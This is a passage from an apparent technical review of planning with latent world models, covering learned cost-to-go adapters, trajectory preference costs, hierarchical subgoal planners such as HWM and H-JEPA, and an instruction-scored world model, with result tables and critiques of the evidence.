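Mylonas and Spyropoulos fitted the cost using the order of observations in time, since the later observations in a run that reached the goal were probably closer to success than the earlier ones. In a maze, they could have trained the cost to match the length of the shortest route, but they chose not to because the method would then depend on knowing the maze. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a robot that has to arrange scattered blocks into a shape.

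The trained part is an adapter, A, a small network that adjusts each patch embedding. The planner compares adjusted embeddings:

c(z, z_g) = mean of (A(z) − A(z_g))²

The predictor still receives the original embeddings, so the adapter can't make predictions worse. The adapter initially changes nothing, so the first planner is identical to one that uses the raw cost.

For an earlier observation e and a later observation l on a successful route to goal g, the loss is

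L = max(0, m + c(l, g) − c(e, g))

The loss is zero once the later observation's cost is lower than the earlier one's by at least the margin m. In the example of the wall with one door, the agent has to step from (4,5), at distance 4.0 from the goal, to (4,4), at distance 4.1. With a margin of 1, that step has a loss of 1.1, and training would change the two costs until the cost of (4,4) was lower by 1.

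The method compares only consecutive recorded observations, and each comparison requires the cost to fall by at least m. If the adapter satisfied all of them, an observation n records before the end of a route would have a cost at least n × m higher than the last one, so the cost would resemble a step count in arbitrary units. However, the loss sets only a minimum difference. If one route from a state takes 10 steps and another takes 30 to the same endpoint, satisfying both requires a difference of at least 30m, so indirect routes push the cost up. The value-guided JEPA loss tends instead to favor the shortest recorded route.

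Loops cause a worse problem. If the ball goes from A to B and back to A before reaching the goal, the loss requires B to have a lower cost than A and A to have a lower cost than B. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore cut out the loop whenever a run returns close to a position it has already visited. They also drop observations in which nothing changed. Detours that never return to an earlier position stay in the data, but most successful runs went fairly directly to the goal.

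### Widening bands and failed runs

Training on DotWall used 12 goals and worked outwards from each one:

1. The planner starts from positions in a square around the goal that extends 6 units in each direction. The adapter stays fixed during these runs.
2. The new comparisons join those from earlier rounds, and the adapter trains on all of them.
3. After three rounds of running and training, the square grows by 6 units, up to 48.

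These squares are the "bands" of the curriculum. They limit only where a run starts. A planner that starts just outside the previous band only has to reach an area where the cost is already reliable, which a short rollout can often do. But the bands ignore walls, so a ball directly across the wall from the goal can fall into an early band even though its route through the doorway is long.

A failed run has no successful ending to rank its observations against, so the method compares them with stored routes that reached the same goal. It takes up to five observations from the run. For each one, it finds the closest match on every stored route under the current adapted cost, then averages the three lowest costs. In an illustration from the paper, one observation averages 0.33 and another 1.35, so the first should have the lower cost to the goal. The method skips near-ties and goals with too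 few successful routes.

This ranking depends on the cost it is meant to improve. If the adapter wrongly places a dead end next to a successful route, the new comparison will reinforce the mistake. But failures were rare. In DotWall, 5,721 of 6,121 runs reached the goal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not test the method without the failed runs, so we don't know how much those runs contributed.

### Fifty paired cases in each environment

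The final tests used ten goals per environment that were not used to train the adapter. Each case ran once with the raw cost and once with the adapted cost, using the same start, goal, world model and search settings both times.

| Cases | Raw cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 (54%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| DotWall, goal in the same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DotWall, goal in the opposite room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
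| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 (82%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| PointMaze, no detour needed | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

In DotWall, the adapted cost solved every case that the raw cost had solved and 22 more, which can't plausibly be chance. PointMaze provides weaker evidence, with a net gain of seven cases, all of them detours.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then moved the wall and doorway to four new arrangements and mapped the cost for four goals in each, without retraining the adapter. They checked how often the position with the shorter route to the goal also had the lower cost. Agreement rose from 71.9% with the raw cost to 85.8% with the adapted cost. For positions across the wall from the goal, it rose from 48.5%, about chance, to 77.1%. Near the doorway, the share of route-shortening steps that increased the cost fell from 39.2% to 15.6%.

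These maps came from rendered pictures, and no planner ran on the new layouts. The DotWall world model had seen only the original layout, so planning on the others would have tested its predictions as well as the learned cost. The wall was also vertical in all four layouts, so the maps don't show how the cost handles a rotated wall. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a similar learned cost still helped after they moved a doorway along the same wall, but its rankings and planning success both collapsed when they rotated the wall.

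### What the planner's own runs add

The method needs a way to detect when a run has succeeded and a way to place the agent at chosen distances from the goal. Both are easy to get in a simulator, but on a real robot someone would have to reset the scene for every run. PointMaze took only 632 runs, but it had four training goals instead of twelve. The number of starting positions also grows quickly with the complexity of the task. With ten values per coordinate, a ball's two coordinates give 100 positions, and six coordinates give a million.

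Recordings alone can sometimes produce a similar improvement. Li and colleagues trained a small network, without any success signal, to predict how many steps apart two LeWorldModel embeddings were in a recorded episode. Planning with this network instead of squared distance raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 7% to 97%. When they shuffled the step counts during training, success was 0%. In a related test, success was 98% when the training pairs came from the whole length of an episode and 37% when no pair was more than 50 steps apart.

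But recordings help only if they include the important places. When doorway crossings were rare in the training pairs, the planner of Li and colleagues failed every trial, and adding more crossings raised success to 100%. The main advantage of the widening bands may be that they make the planner produce these crossings itself. The random 50-action episodes that trained the DotWall world model had no goal and probably contained few complete routes between the rooms. Mylonas and Spyropoulos didn't compare their adapter with one trained on those episodes, so it isn't clear how many of the 6,121 runs were necessary.

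Both kinds of training data consist of real observations, but the planner has to score imagined ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports that, on a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a cost trained on the number of frames between observations raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 26% to 98%. At equal straight-line distance, this cost was 24% higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs on the same side, while squared distance was 4% lower.

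On the original LeWorldModel weights, whose predictions were less accurate, the same cost's average error rose from 10 frames on real embeddings to 18 on imagined ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* added imagined embeddings to the training data, which removed most of the difference, but planning still succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 70% when the cost was a linear readout of the ball's position. The adapter could have the same weakness with a poor predictor, because it also trains on real observations. Its planning results suggest that the DotWall and PointMaze predictors were accurate enough.

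Neither environment involves pushing or grasping objects. On Push-T, Li and colleagues trained a cost on the true positions of the objects and added it to embedding distance. For goals 75 steps away, success rose only from 16% to 22%, even though the planner's choices ended much closer to the goal. An adapter that improves ranking may therefore raise success less on manipulation tasks than it did in the mazes.

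### Preferences over whole imagined paths

The adapter scores one imagined state at a time. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*, instead learn a cost for the whole imagined path, so two plans that end in the same place can get different scores. For a path τ with T steps and a goal g, the cost is

S(τ | g) = average over t of ℓ(z_t, z_{t+1} − z_t, z_g − z_t, t/max(T − 1, 1))

Here ℓ is a small trained network whose output is never negative. Its inputs are the current embedding, the change to the next embedding, the difference from the goal, and the step's position along the path.

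Training compares a better path with a worse one:

L = log(1 + exp(−(S(worse) − S(better)) / β))

With β = 0.2, the value the researchers used, the loss is 0.69 when the two paths cost the same, 0.13 when the worse path costs 0.4 more and 2.13 when it costs 0.4 less. Researchers also use this loss to learn from people's choices between two options, but nobody judges the paths here. The better path always comes from an expert demonstration, and the worse one is one of the following:

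- the same demonstration paired with the goal of a different one
- the same demonstration with noise added to every embedding except the first and last
- a failed run by the planner from the same start towards the same goal

After each pass through the training data, the planner attempts 200 tasks using only LeWorldModel's usual cost, the endpoint distance, so its failures include plans that this cost wrongly favored. The failures go into a memory of up to 2,048 pairs, which discards the oldest when full. These failures train only the path cost. The other two comparisons also train the encoder, which is frozen in the adapter study but not here.

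For the final planner, Huang and colleagues rescale the path cost so that its spread is similar to the other cost's, then add the two. They set the path cost's weight separately for each task. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Cost used in planning | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Endpoint distance | 96% | 74% | 86% | 87% | 85.8% |
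| Traj-LeWM | Endpoint distance | 98% | 80% | 84% | 94% | 89.0% |
| Traj-LeWM | Path cost | 78% | 69% | 94% | 80% | 80.3% |
| Traj-LeWM | Both | 99% | 88% | 93% | 94% | 93.5% |

Traj-LeWM beats LeWorldModel by 3, 14, 7 and 7 points, but LeWorldModel's scores depend a lot on the test settings. Bai and Xiong measured LeWorldModel at 97% on TwoRoom and 96% on Reacher, both higher than Traj-LeWM's results. The last three rows are easier to compare because they use the same trained model. Adding the path cost to endpoint distance raised scores by 8 points on Cube and 9 on Reacher. It made no difference on TwoRoom, so the gain over LeWorldModel there must have come from training. Used alone, the path cost was 20 points worse than endpoint distance on Push-T, where Bai and Xiong's learned cost also did badly.

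Huang and colleagues also paired successful and failed runs that had nearly the same endpoint distance. The path cost was lower for the successful run in 83% to 94% of pairs, depending on the task, so the path cost contains information that the endpoint distance doesn't. In another test, adding noise to the middle of a path raised its cost almost every time. That is weaker evidence, since training had taught the network to do this.

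On a real Franka arm, successes rose from 10 to 14 of 20 trials and collisions fell from four to two. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the goals were only 1.5 seconds ahead. The method needs expert demonstrations, a test for success and an environment that can be reset to the start of a demonstration, so that the planner can attempt the same task.

### How close these costs come to a critic

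The adapter and the path cost learn from stored experience, like the critic in LeCun's 2022 design. Both methods alternate between acting and training. The adapter is closer to a critic in form because it scores a single state. It also learns mostly from the planner's own behavior, while Traj-LeWM takes all its good examples from experts.

However, LeCun's critic learns from recorded amounts of discomfort, whereas the adapter learns from the order of states in time and the path cost learns from preferences. Neither the adapter nor the path cost predicts a fixed intrinsic cost. If the only intrinsic cost were 1 for every step before the goal, the remaining cost would fall along every successful route. The adapter's ranking loss would then put the states on each of those routes in the right order, so the adapter would do much of what a critic does.

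With other intrinsic costs, the ranking loss would miss things that a critic could learn. Suppose a robot reaches its goal by two routes across the workshop, one that touches the heater and one that goes around it. The ranking loss only trains the cost to be lower for later observations than for earlier ones on the same route. Both routes count as successes, so nothing in the loss gives the first one a higher cost. LeCun's critic would be trained to give it a higher cost, because the critic's training targets include the intrinsic cost of the burn.

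A designer could add a separate cost for heat during planning, but the adapter's units are arbitrary. Doubling the margin and every adapted cost would leave the adapter's ranking unchanged but halve the relative weight of the heat term. The designer would therefore have to choose a weight for heat, as Huang and colleagues did for the path cost in each task.

Traj-LeWM could learn to avoid the heater if its success test counted a burn as a failure, because the failed run would then become the worse path in a comparison. But the comparison would indicate only that the demonstration was better, not how bad the burn was.

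## Passing latent subgoals between levels of a planner

The learned costs in the last two sections change how a planner measures its distance from a far-off goal. A planner can instead keep plain embedding distance and aim for a closer target. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* presents HWM, a system that finds its own intermediate targets, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needed people to supply them as photographs. A slow model predicts far ahead in large steps to produce an embedding on the way to the goal. A fast model then plans the individual movements that lead to that embedding.

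### Compressing actions into macro-actions

The fast model is an ordinary latent world model, with the same architecture as V-JEPA 2-AC in the robot trials. The slow model works in the same latent space but predicts the embedding at the end of a chunk of actions. Searching over every action in every chunk would be as hard as before, so HWM compresses each chunk into a macro-action, a short list of numbers. On the robot arm, four numbers represent up to four seconds of movement.

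Macro-actions come from recordings, without rewards or task labels:

1. Training draws a segment from a recording and picks a few frames in it as waypoints. The robot version uses three, with the middle one at a random time.
2. An action encoder, A, turns the actions between two neighboring waypoints into a macro-action, m.
3. The slow model, S, predicts the embedding of the next waypoint from m and the waypoints so far.
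4. Training adjusts A and S together to reduce the L1 distance between the predicted and the actual embedding.

The four numbers in a macro-action have no preset meaning. The action encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict where a chunk of actions ends up. HWM never turns a macro-action back into movements, because the planner needs only the embedding that S predicts for it. A search could therefore settle on four numbers that match no movement the arm can make. To guard against this, HWM stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training, starts its search from their mean and spread, and clips each number to the range between their 2nd and 98th percentiles.

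### One replanning cycle

The slow planner looks for macro-actions that end at the goal:

C_slow(m_1, …, m_H) = || S(m_1, …, m_H; z) − z_g ||_1

Here z is the current embedding and z_g the goal embedding. The first step of the best plan, m*_1, gives the subgoal:

z_sub = S(m*_1; z)

The fast planner then looks for ordinary actions that end at the subgoal:

C_fast(a_1, …, a_h) = || F(a_1, …, a_h; z) − z_sub ||_1

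Both costs are the plain distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses, and only the target differs. On the Franka arm, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The encoder embeds the current camera image and the goal image.
2. CEM draws 3,000 pairs of macro-actions, scores them with C_slow and keeps the best 22. It does this for 15 rounds.
3. The slow model predicts the embedding after the first macro-action of the best pair, which becomes the subgoal. The planner discards the rest of the slow plan.
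4. CEM draws 800 pairs of arm movements, scores them with C_fast and keeps the best 12, for five rounds.
5. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again with a new subgoal.

The two searches together need about 98,000 single-step predictions per cycle. The flat (single-level) planner in the same trials needs 216,000, because it rolls out 36,000 candidates for six steps each.

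The slow planner also has to plan less far ahead as the goal gets closer. On Push-T, with a goal 75 steps away, its first plan has five macro-actions. It replans every 25 steps, and each new plan is one macro-action shorter.

### Moving away from the goal first

Passing subgoals helps with problems like the wall with one door from the first section, where a planner that looked three moves ahead got stuck. The door at (5,1) is seven moves from the start at (2,5), and the goal is another seven moves beyond the door.

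Suppose a macro-action covers seven moves and the slow planner searches over pairs of macro-actions. Every pair that ends at the goal reaches the door at the end of the first macro-action, so the door becomes the subgoal. C_slow scores only the state at the end of the second macro-action, so it doesn't penalize a plan for initially moving away from the goal to reach the door.

The fast planner can now use straight-line distance safely because the wall isn't between the agent and its new target. Looking three moves ahead, it goes to (3,3), then (4,1), then through the door. From the door, the way to the goal is open too.

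Picking up a cup works the same way. The first macro-action can reach for the cup and the second carry it to its destination. Only the final scene enters C_slow. The fast planner gets a target in which the gripper is already at the cup.

### Results on an arm, a block and mazes

The researchers tested HWM with three world models. The flat planner in each row uses the same type of model as HWM, but without the slow level.

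| World model and task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| PLDM, mazes, distance 5–8 | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM, mazes, distance 9–12 | 84% | 95% |
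| PLDM, mazes, distance 13–16 | 44% | 83% |

The arm received a single goal image for each task. Each pick-and-place figure comes from 50 trials, made up of five repeats of ten layouts, and the repeats nearly always had the same outcome. With the cup, HWM succeeded in at least four of five repeats on seven layouts and mostly failed on the other three. The evidence is closer to ten trials than to fifty, so the paper's confidence interval of 55% to 82% is too narrow. The difference between seven layouts and none is still too large to be chance.

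The failures came mainly from misjudging depth and near misses. With a hand-made photograph of the grasp as a subgoal, both planners reached 80% on both objects, so the slow model's own subgoals were nearly as useful as the photograph for the cup and somewhat less useful for the box.

HWM's gain on the hardest mazes may be smaller than the table shows. A separate comparison of model sizes in the same paper lists what appears to be the same flat planner at 63% instead of 44%, without an explanation. If the 63% figure is correct, HWM would be ahead by 20 points instead of 39.

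Neither extra parameters nor extra computation explains HWM's gains. On Push-T at 75 steps, a flat model slightly larger than HWM's two models combined reached only 15%. HWM also matched the flat planner's best results with as little as a third of the planning time.

When the slow planner searched over each chunk's raw actions, strung together, instead of macro-actions, success on the hardest mazes fell from 83% to 37%. On the arm, describing each chunk by the gripper's net movement produced plans that matched an expert's movements less well, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.88. Net movement leaves out too much, because a gripper that goes down, closes around a cup and comes back up has hardly moved overall.

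The slow model's steps also have to be long enough. Success on the hardest mazes was 50% with 6-step macro-actions, 77% with 10 steps and 75% with 14. Long steps help because errors have fewer chances to accumulate. On recordings of robot arms, the fast model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but beyond 1.5 seconds a single prediction by the slow model was more accurate than a chain of fast ones.

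The paper also compares HWM with two robot policies that follow written instructions. π0.5 placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%, and an earlier version, π0-FAST, did so in 52% and 18%. The comparison is uneven because the policies had about 77 times as much training data and an extra camera on the wrist, while HWM had a photograph of the exact result.

The instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" sent the arm toward a shelf in the background, and the policies responded reliably only when the researchers put a plate at the target and named it in the instruction. The results therefore compare two complete set-ups and don't isolate the effect of specifying a goal by image or by words. On the cup task, the best language-driven policy and HWM were nearly tied.

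### Subgoals that the fast planner can't use

A subgoal on a good route is useless if the fast planner can't reach it. On the Franka, the fast planner looks only two movements ahead, so it can reach a subgoal only if nearly every movement reduces the distance to it. HWM reports that the size of the macro-action affects both planners. With fewer than four numbers in the macro-action, the slow planner often failed to find a valid plan. With many more, its plans were usually valid, but the fast planner had trouble reaching the subgoals.

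A likely reason is that a richer macro-action can describe more complicated behavior, such as grasping a cup and carrying it away. The first subgoal would then show the cup already moved, and the fast planner would again have to move away from its target before approaching it.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues found a worse problem when they added a slow level to LeWorldModel (*Mind the Gap*, 2026). Their system, Hi-LeWM, keeps LeWorldModel frozen and trains only the slow model and the action encoder, which represents each macro-action with 32 numbers. The table gives success rates on Push-T for the best settings they found.

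| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWorldModel | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| Hi-LeWM, unrestricted search | 89% | 39% | 15% |
| Hi-LeWM, search near recorded macro-actions | 89% | 49% | 33% |
| The same, with one fixed list of subgoals | 71% | 64% | 22% |

The second level made planning worse at every distance when its search was unrestricted. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the predicted subgoals with the embeddings of future frames from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73%, so the fast planner could usually follow good subgoals, and the slow planner was supplying bad ones.

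They then checked the slow model's predictions two macro-actions ahead. Its squared error was 0.081 after the first and 0.216 after the second with the recorded macro-actions, compared with 0.347 and 0.011 with the ones CEM chose. CEM had found pairs of macro-actions that appeared to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a first embedding far from the recorded one.

C_slow allows this because it scores only the end of the plan. HWM can therefore route an agent through a door, but the search can also choose anything as an intermediate subgoal. A large error at the first step might only mean that the plan takes a different but equally good route. But when the team decoded the chosen subgoals, the images were blurred and didn't look like states the agent could reach.

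Caselli and colleagues' repair keeps the search close to real behavior by encoding many action sequences from the training recordings and letting CEM try only small changes to them. This is stricter than HWM's clipping, which limits each value separately and so still allows combinations of values that never occurred in the recordings. With the repair, success at 75 steps rose from 15% to 33%.

At 50 steps, the planner did best, reaching 64%, when it chose its subgoals once at the start and worked through them in order. Constant replanning may have kept replacing good subgoals before the agent reached them. At 75 steps, the fixed list did worse than replanning because the agent couldn't correct a wrong list.

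The comparison with the flat planner gives Hi-LeWM some advantages. At 50 steps, Hi-LeWM's slow search alone tried 60,000 candidates per plan, while the flat planner tried 9,000, and the team also tested more settings for Hi-LeWM. The 11-point gain at that distance may partly come from the larger search. The finding that unrestricted subgoals hurt performance is more secure, because Hi-LeWM with unrestricted subgoals did worse than the flat planner despite these advantages.

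Caselli and colleagues point out that HWM did much better on Push-T with DINO-WM, a larger model, so their result isn't evidence against hierarchy in general. On a cube-moving task, the second level didn't hurt performance even with an unrestricted search, and at 75 steps success rose from 53% to 67%.

### A separate latent space for each level

In HWM, the subgoal is a full embedding, and the fast planner tries to match all of it, including details the slow model can't predict. For example, a four-legged robot's position after four seconds may be predictable while the exact angle of each leg is not, in which case the leg angles in the subgoal are guesses.

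*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. The first level is LeWorldModel. A second encoder, E_2, turns first-level embeddings into second-level ones, and a predictor at that level takes steps twice as long. Further levels follow the same pattern. All levels train together, each with its own prediction loss and SIGReg term.

The top level minimizes the squared distance to the goal's embedding in its own space. The level below has to compare its predictions with a subgoal from a different space, so it first passes them through the upper encoder:

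C_fast(a_1, …, a_h) = || E_2(F(a_1, …, a_h; z)) − z_sub ||²

If E_2 discards leg angles, this cost doesn't depend on them, so the fast planner can move the legs in any way that gets the robot to the right place.

The upper levels do drop such details if the details change much faster than the rest of the state. In Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, a probe could recover the robot's position at every level, but it recovered the joint angles less accurately at higher levels. This happened without any labels marking the joint angles as unimportant. The angles change many times faster than the position, so they are harder to predict over long steps, and the prediction loss discourages the encoder from keeping them.

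On AntMaze, the success rate was 18% for flat LeWorldModel, 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. Zhang and colleagues also used the same code, data and training settings to build a version of HWM, in which all levels share one latent space. It did better than the flat planner, but with three levels its success rate was only a little over half of H-JEPA's. The two kinds of hierarchy performed about equally in a four-room environment and on Push-T.

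Adding levels can also hurt performance. On Push-T, the planner reached 45% with two levels, 17% with three and less than 1% with four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of data, because deeper models need longer clips and Push-T episodes are short. The four-level model trained on only 14% as many clips per epoch as the flat one.

In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead argue that the four-level model fails because one top-level step covers 40 environment steps, too long to represent the separate contacts between the agent and the block. Zhang and colleagues' tests favor the first explanation. When they planned with only the lowest level of the four-level model, success was still 1%, so the training had left even that level unusable. In the three-level model, the lowest level alone succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 17% for the full hierarchy, so the upper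 levels were misdirecting it.

H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical robot. On real robot video, Zhang and colleagues scored its plans against the paths that human operators had taken, and two-level plans followed those paths more closely than one-level plans. The method needed an inverse-dynamics loss on this data because the background was easier to predict than the arm, which is much the same reason LeWorldModel needed one on SLIM.

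### Learning to propose plans

Every level of H-JEPA searches by gradient descent, which is slow. Li and colleagues measured up to 92 seconds per episode on a fast graphics card, nearly all of it spent searching. WARP-JEPA freezes the trained H-JEPA models and replaces most of the search with networks that propose plans directly. At the top level, a network proposes 32 sequences of macro-actions, the world model predicts where each one ends, and the planner picks the sequence with the lowest cost. Each lower level chooses among 16 proposals.

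The proposal networks train on two objectives, lowering the predicted cost of the best proposal and keeping at least one proposal close to the recordings. The second objective, like the repair to Hi-LeWM, steers the planner toward macro-actions that correspond to real behavior.

On the three environments with distant goals, episodes ran 10 to 19 times faster. Success with two levels rose from 45% to 79% on AntMaze and from 41% to 65% on Push-T. The baseline figures come from H-JEPA models that Li and colleagues trained themselves with the official settings. Their three-level model reached 59% on AntMaze with the original search and 81% with learned proposals. Zhang and colleagues reported 73% with the original search, so results for this architecture vary quite a bit between training runs.

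On Push-T, the faster planner, which uses proposals instead of gradient search, succeeded slightly more often even though its plans had higher costs. Gradient search lowered the median top-level cost to 17, compared with 74 for the best proposals and 215 for the experts' own macro-actions. The proposals succeeded in 48% of trials and gradient search in 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. The slow model's cost estimates are evidently too imprecise for the extra search to improve the success rate.

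Better proposals can't correct a bad world model, though. On Push-T with four levels, every version of WARP-JEPA still failed almost every time.

### Subgoals from demonstrations, without a goal image

Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, do without the upper search altogether. They train a network, G, on successful demonstrations to predict which embedding comes 25 steps later:

|| G(z_t) − z_{t+25} ||²

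Every 25 steps, G predicts the next subgoal, and CEM uses a frozen LeWorldModel to find actions that reach it. G takes no actions or goal as input. The demonstrations don't need recorded actions, so a video of someone doing the task could in principle be enough if a world model for the environment already exists. This simple version of G also takes two earlier subgoals as input. A second version uses a diffusion model, which generates three future subgoals by removing noise in steps.

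On Push-T, the diffusion version succeeded in 92% of trials that started 75 steps from the end of a demonstration, compared with 4% for flat LeWorldModel. From random starting positions it succeeded in 82%, and the flat planner never succeeded. The 92% isn't comparable with HWM's 61%, because HWM had to reach a different goal in each trial, while FF-JEPA always had to move the block to the same place, which G had learned from thousands of demonstrations.

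The user therefore sets the goal by choosing demonstrations, and a new target position would require new ones. Collecting them may be practical, since 200 good demonstrations were enough for 76% success from random starts. But the method loses the main convenience of a goal image, which is that the user can change the goal without any training.

G's subgoals can fail in the same ways as the others. Masip and colleagues describe some subgoals in which the agent was missing from the scene, and others that looked reasonable but probably placed the agent too far from its current position. Allowing more than about 250 steps added little success, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from bad subgoals rather than a lack of time.

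### Cost-to-go, or shorter distances?

A planner with the exact cost-to-go could choose well by looking one step ahead, so it wouldn't need a second level. HWM's slow planner instead uses plain embedding distance and succeeds when its rollout is long enough to end near the goal, where that distance is reliable. In the grid, two macro-actions of three moves each would be too short to get around the wall, so the slow planner would send the agent to (4,5), where it would stay.

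The tests mostly exclude goals beyond the top level's planning range. In all four of H-JEPA's simulated environments, the top level of the two-level planner can plan at least as far ahead as the length of a typical demonstrated route to the goal. On AntMaze, for instance, it can plan 90 steps ahead, and the expert's routes take 82 on average. How these planners would perform on more distant goals is largely unknown.

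Subgoals shorten the distance over which the fast planner's cost has to be right. Zhang and colleagues measured how steadily the cost fell along expert routes, on a scale where 1 means it fell at every step. On AntMaze, the first-level distance to the final goal scored 0.48, while the distance to the next subgoal scored 0.94. The other three environments showed the same pattern. However, these subgoals came from the expert's route, so the measurement assumes good subgoals are already available.

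H-JEPA might also supply something closer to a cost-to-go, because distances in its upper latent spaces follow the corridors of a maze better than first-level distances do. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately by searching with the first-level model alone but measuring the distance to the final goal in an upper level's space. The table shows results for the three-level models.

| Environment | Flat LeWorldModel | First-level search, best upper-level distance | Full hierarchy |
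|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18% | 22% | 73% |
| Four rooms | 41% | 71% | 96% |
| Cube | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| Push-T | 40% | 28% | 17% |

In the four rooms, the new distance accounts for a large part of the gain, since the same first-level search reached only 43% with its own distance. On Cube, the upper-level distances brought no clear benefit but the full hierarchy did far better, so the gain must come from dividing the task into shorter pieces. On AntMaze, neither the upper-level distance nor dividing the task is enough by itself. The upper-level distance alone reached 22%, and the hierarchy with a single shared space did much worse than H-JEPA.

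Hierarchy mainly shortens the distances, and separate latent spaces can improve the upper-level cost where position changes slowly and other details change fast. The improved distance still isn't a cost-to-go, because it doesn't count the remaining steps. HWM's cost has the same limitation, so two slow plans that end in the same place score the same even if one takes twice as long.

A designer could give the slow planner a learned cost-to-go like those in the value-guided JEPA work. Such costs tend to be inaccurate for distant goals, but a goal 80 steps away is only four steps away for a level whose steps are 20 times longer. Destrade and colleagues suggested a hierarchy for this reason. HWM, H-JEPA and WARP-JEPA still use embedding distance at the top level, and FF-JEPA has no cost there.

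## Scoring imagined futures against an instruction: Grounded World Model

The JEPA planners so far take their goals from pictures or demonstrations, which someone has to produce first. A sentence is much easier to supply. Grounded World Model (GWM) scores imagined futures directly against a written instruction such as "pick up the fruit".

LeWorldModel can't do this because its encoder has no input for words. A separate text encoder could turn the word "banana" into an embedding of the same size as a picture's, but the distance between the two embeddings would mean nothing because the networks would have been trained independently. The tenth number might vary with the gripper's height in one and with the topic of the sentence in the other. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains a model to turn instructions into targets in the visual space. GWM instead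 makes its predictions inside a model that already handles both sentences and videos.

### From a joint trajectory to a cost

That model is Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, built for search. It turns a text, an image or a video into a single vector, with 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version. Its training uses matching and non-matching pairs, such as a description with the right video and with a wrong one, and gives the matching pairs higher cosine similarity:

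cos(x, y) = x·y / (||x|| ||y||)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose an instruction has the vector (3, 4) and two imagined futures have the vectors (4, 3) and (5, 0). Their similarities to the instruction are 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.6, so the first future fits better.

The embedding model has two stages. A vision encoder, E, turns a clip into a set of tokens, which are lists of numbers that keep much of the layout of each frame. A language model then reads the tokens together with any text and condenses them into one vector. GWM's developers call this second stage the readout, B. They freeze both stages and train a predictor, F, to sit between them. For one candidate action sequence, the calculation goes like this:

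1. A renderer draws the robot carrying out the candidate motion, on a black background, as the external camera would see it. The drawing shows only the robot.
2. The vision encoder reads the current camera image and the drawn frames.
3. The predictor estimates the tokens that the encoder would produce for a real video of the next few seconds, including whatever the robot moves. A six-frame clip has 1,620 tokens of 4,096 numbers each.
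4. The readout condenses the predicted tokens into one vector, z.
5. The readout also produces a goal vector, z_g, from the instruction, the current image and a fixed prompt that asks for the video that best completes the task.
6. The cost is −cos(z, z_g), so the future most similar to the instruction is the cheapest.

The predictor predicts the whole clip in one pass, so errors don't accumulate as they do in a rollout. It trains on video and recorded robot motion without instructions or task labels, and language enters only through the frozen embedding model.

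The planner ranks candidates by this cost without comparing it with a threshold, so it will choose one even if none does what the user asked. Unlike distance to a goal photograph, cosine similarity to a sentence has no fixed value that means "done".

### WISER: 288 unseen tasks and twelve motions

GWM's developers built a simulated test called WISER, in which a robot arm has to pick up one of four cubes and put it on one of three pictures. The instructions often require some knowledge of the world. One is to put the purple cube "onto the fast food chain known for the golden arches". The 288 test tasks have new pictures, cube colors and wording, but every motion they require appears in the training demonstrations.

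GWM succeeded in 87% of the test tasks. The developers also fine-tuned ten vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take an image and an instruction and output movements directly. The VLAs averaged 90% on the training tasks but 22% on the unseen ones, where the best VLA reached 47%.

The comparison favors GWM in one respect, because its planner chooses among 12 recorded motions while the VLAs had to generate their own movements. The 12 motions cover every combination of cube and picture, so random guessing would succeed 8% of the time. However, the VLAs mostly failed by choosing the wrong cube or picture, a choice GWM also had to make.

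GWM also used a script that split each instruction into a picking part and a placing part, and the planner switched between them when the gripper made contact with a cube. Without this split, GWM's success rate fell to 73%. The same split lowered the best VLA's success rate from 47% to 30%, so the fairest comparison uses whole instructions for both, 73% against 47%.

GWM's developers suspect that VLAs lose some of their underlying models' knowledge during fine-tuning. The vision-language model inside the best VLA could identify the right picture in 81% of test scenes before fine-tuning, but afterwards the robot reached the right picture in only 51%. Identifying a picture is easier than moving an arm to it, so the gap doesn't prove that knowledge was lost. GWM avoids this risk by leaving the embedding model unchanged.

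### Errors of cost and errors of prediction

A planner like this can fail because it predicts the wrong future or because it scores the right future badly. The oracle test separates these two causes by giving the readout real video of what each of the 12 motions would lead to, instead of a prediction. Success on the unseen tasks rose from 87% to 93%.

About 6 of the 13 points that GWM lost therefore came from prediction. The other 7 were still lost when the futures were exact, so they came from the cost or from the execution of the chosen motion. This split is approximate because the oracle isn't a strict upper limit. On the training tasks, GWM scored 92% with predicted futures and 90% with real ones.

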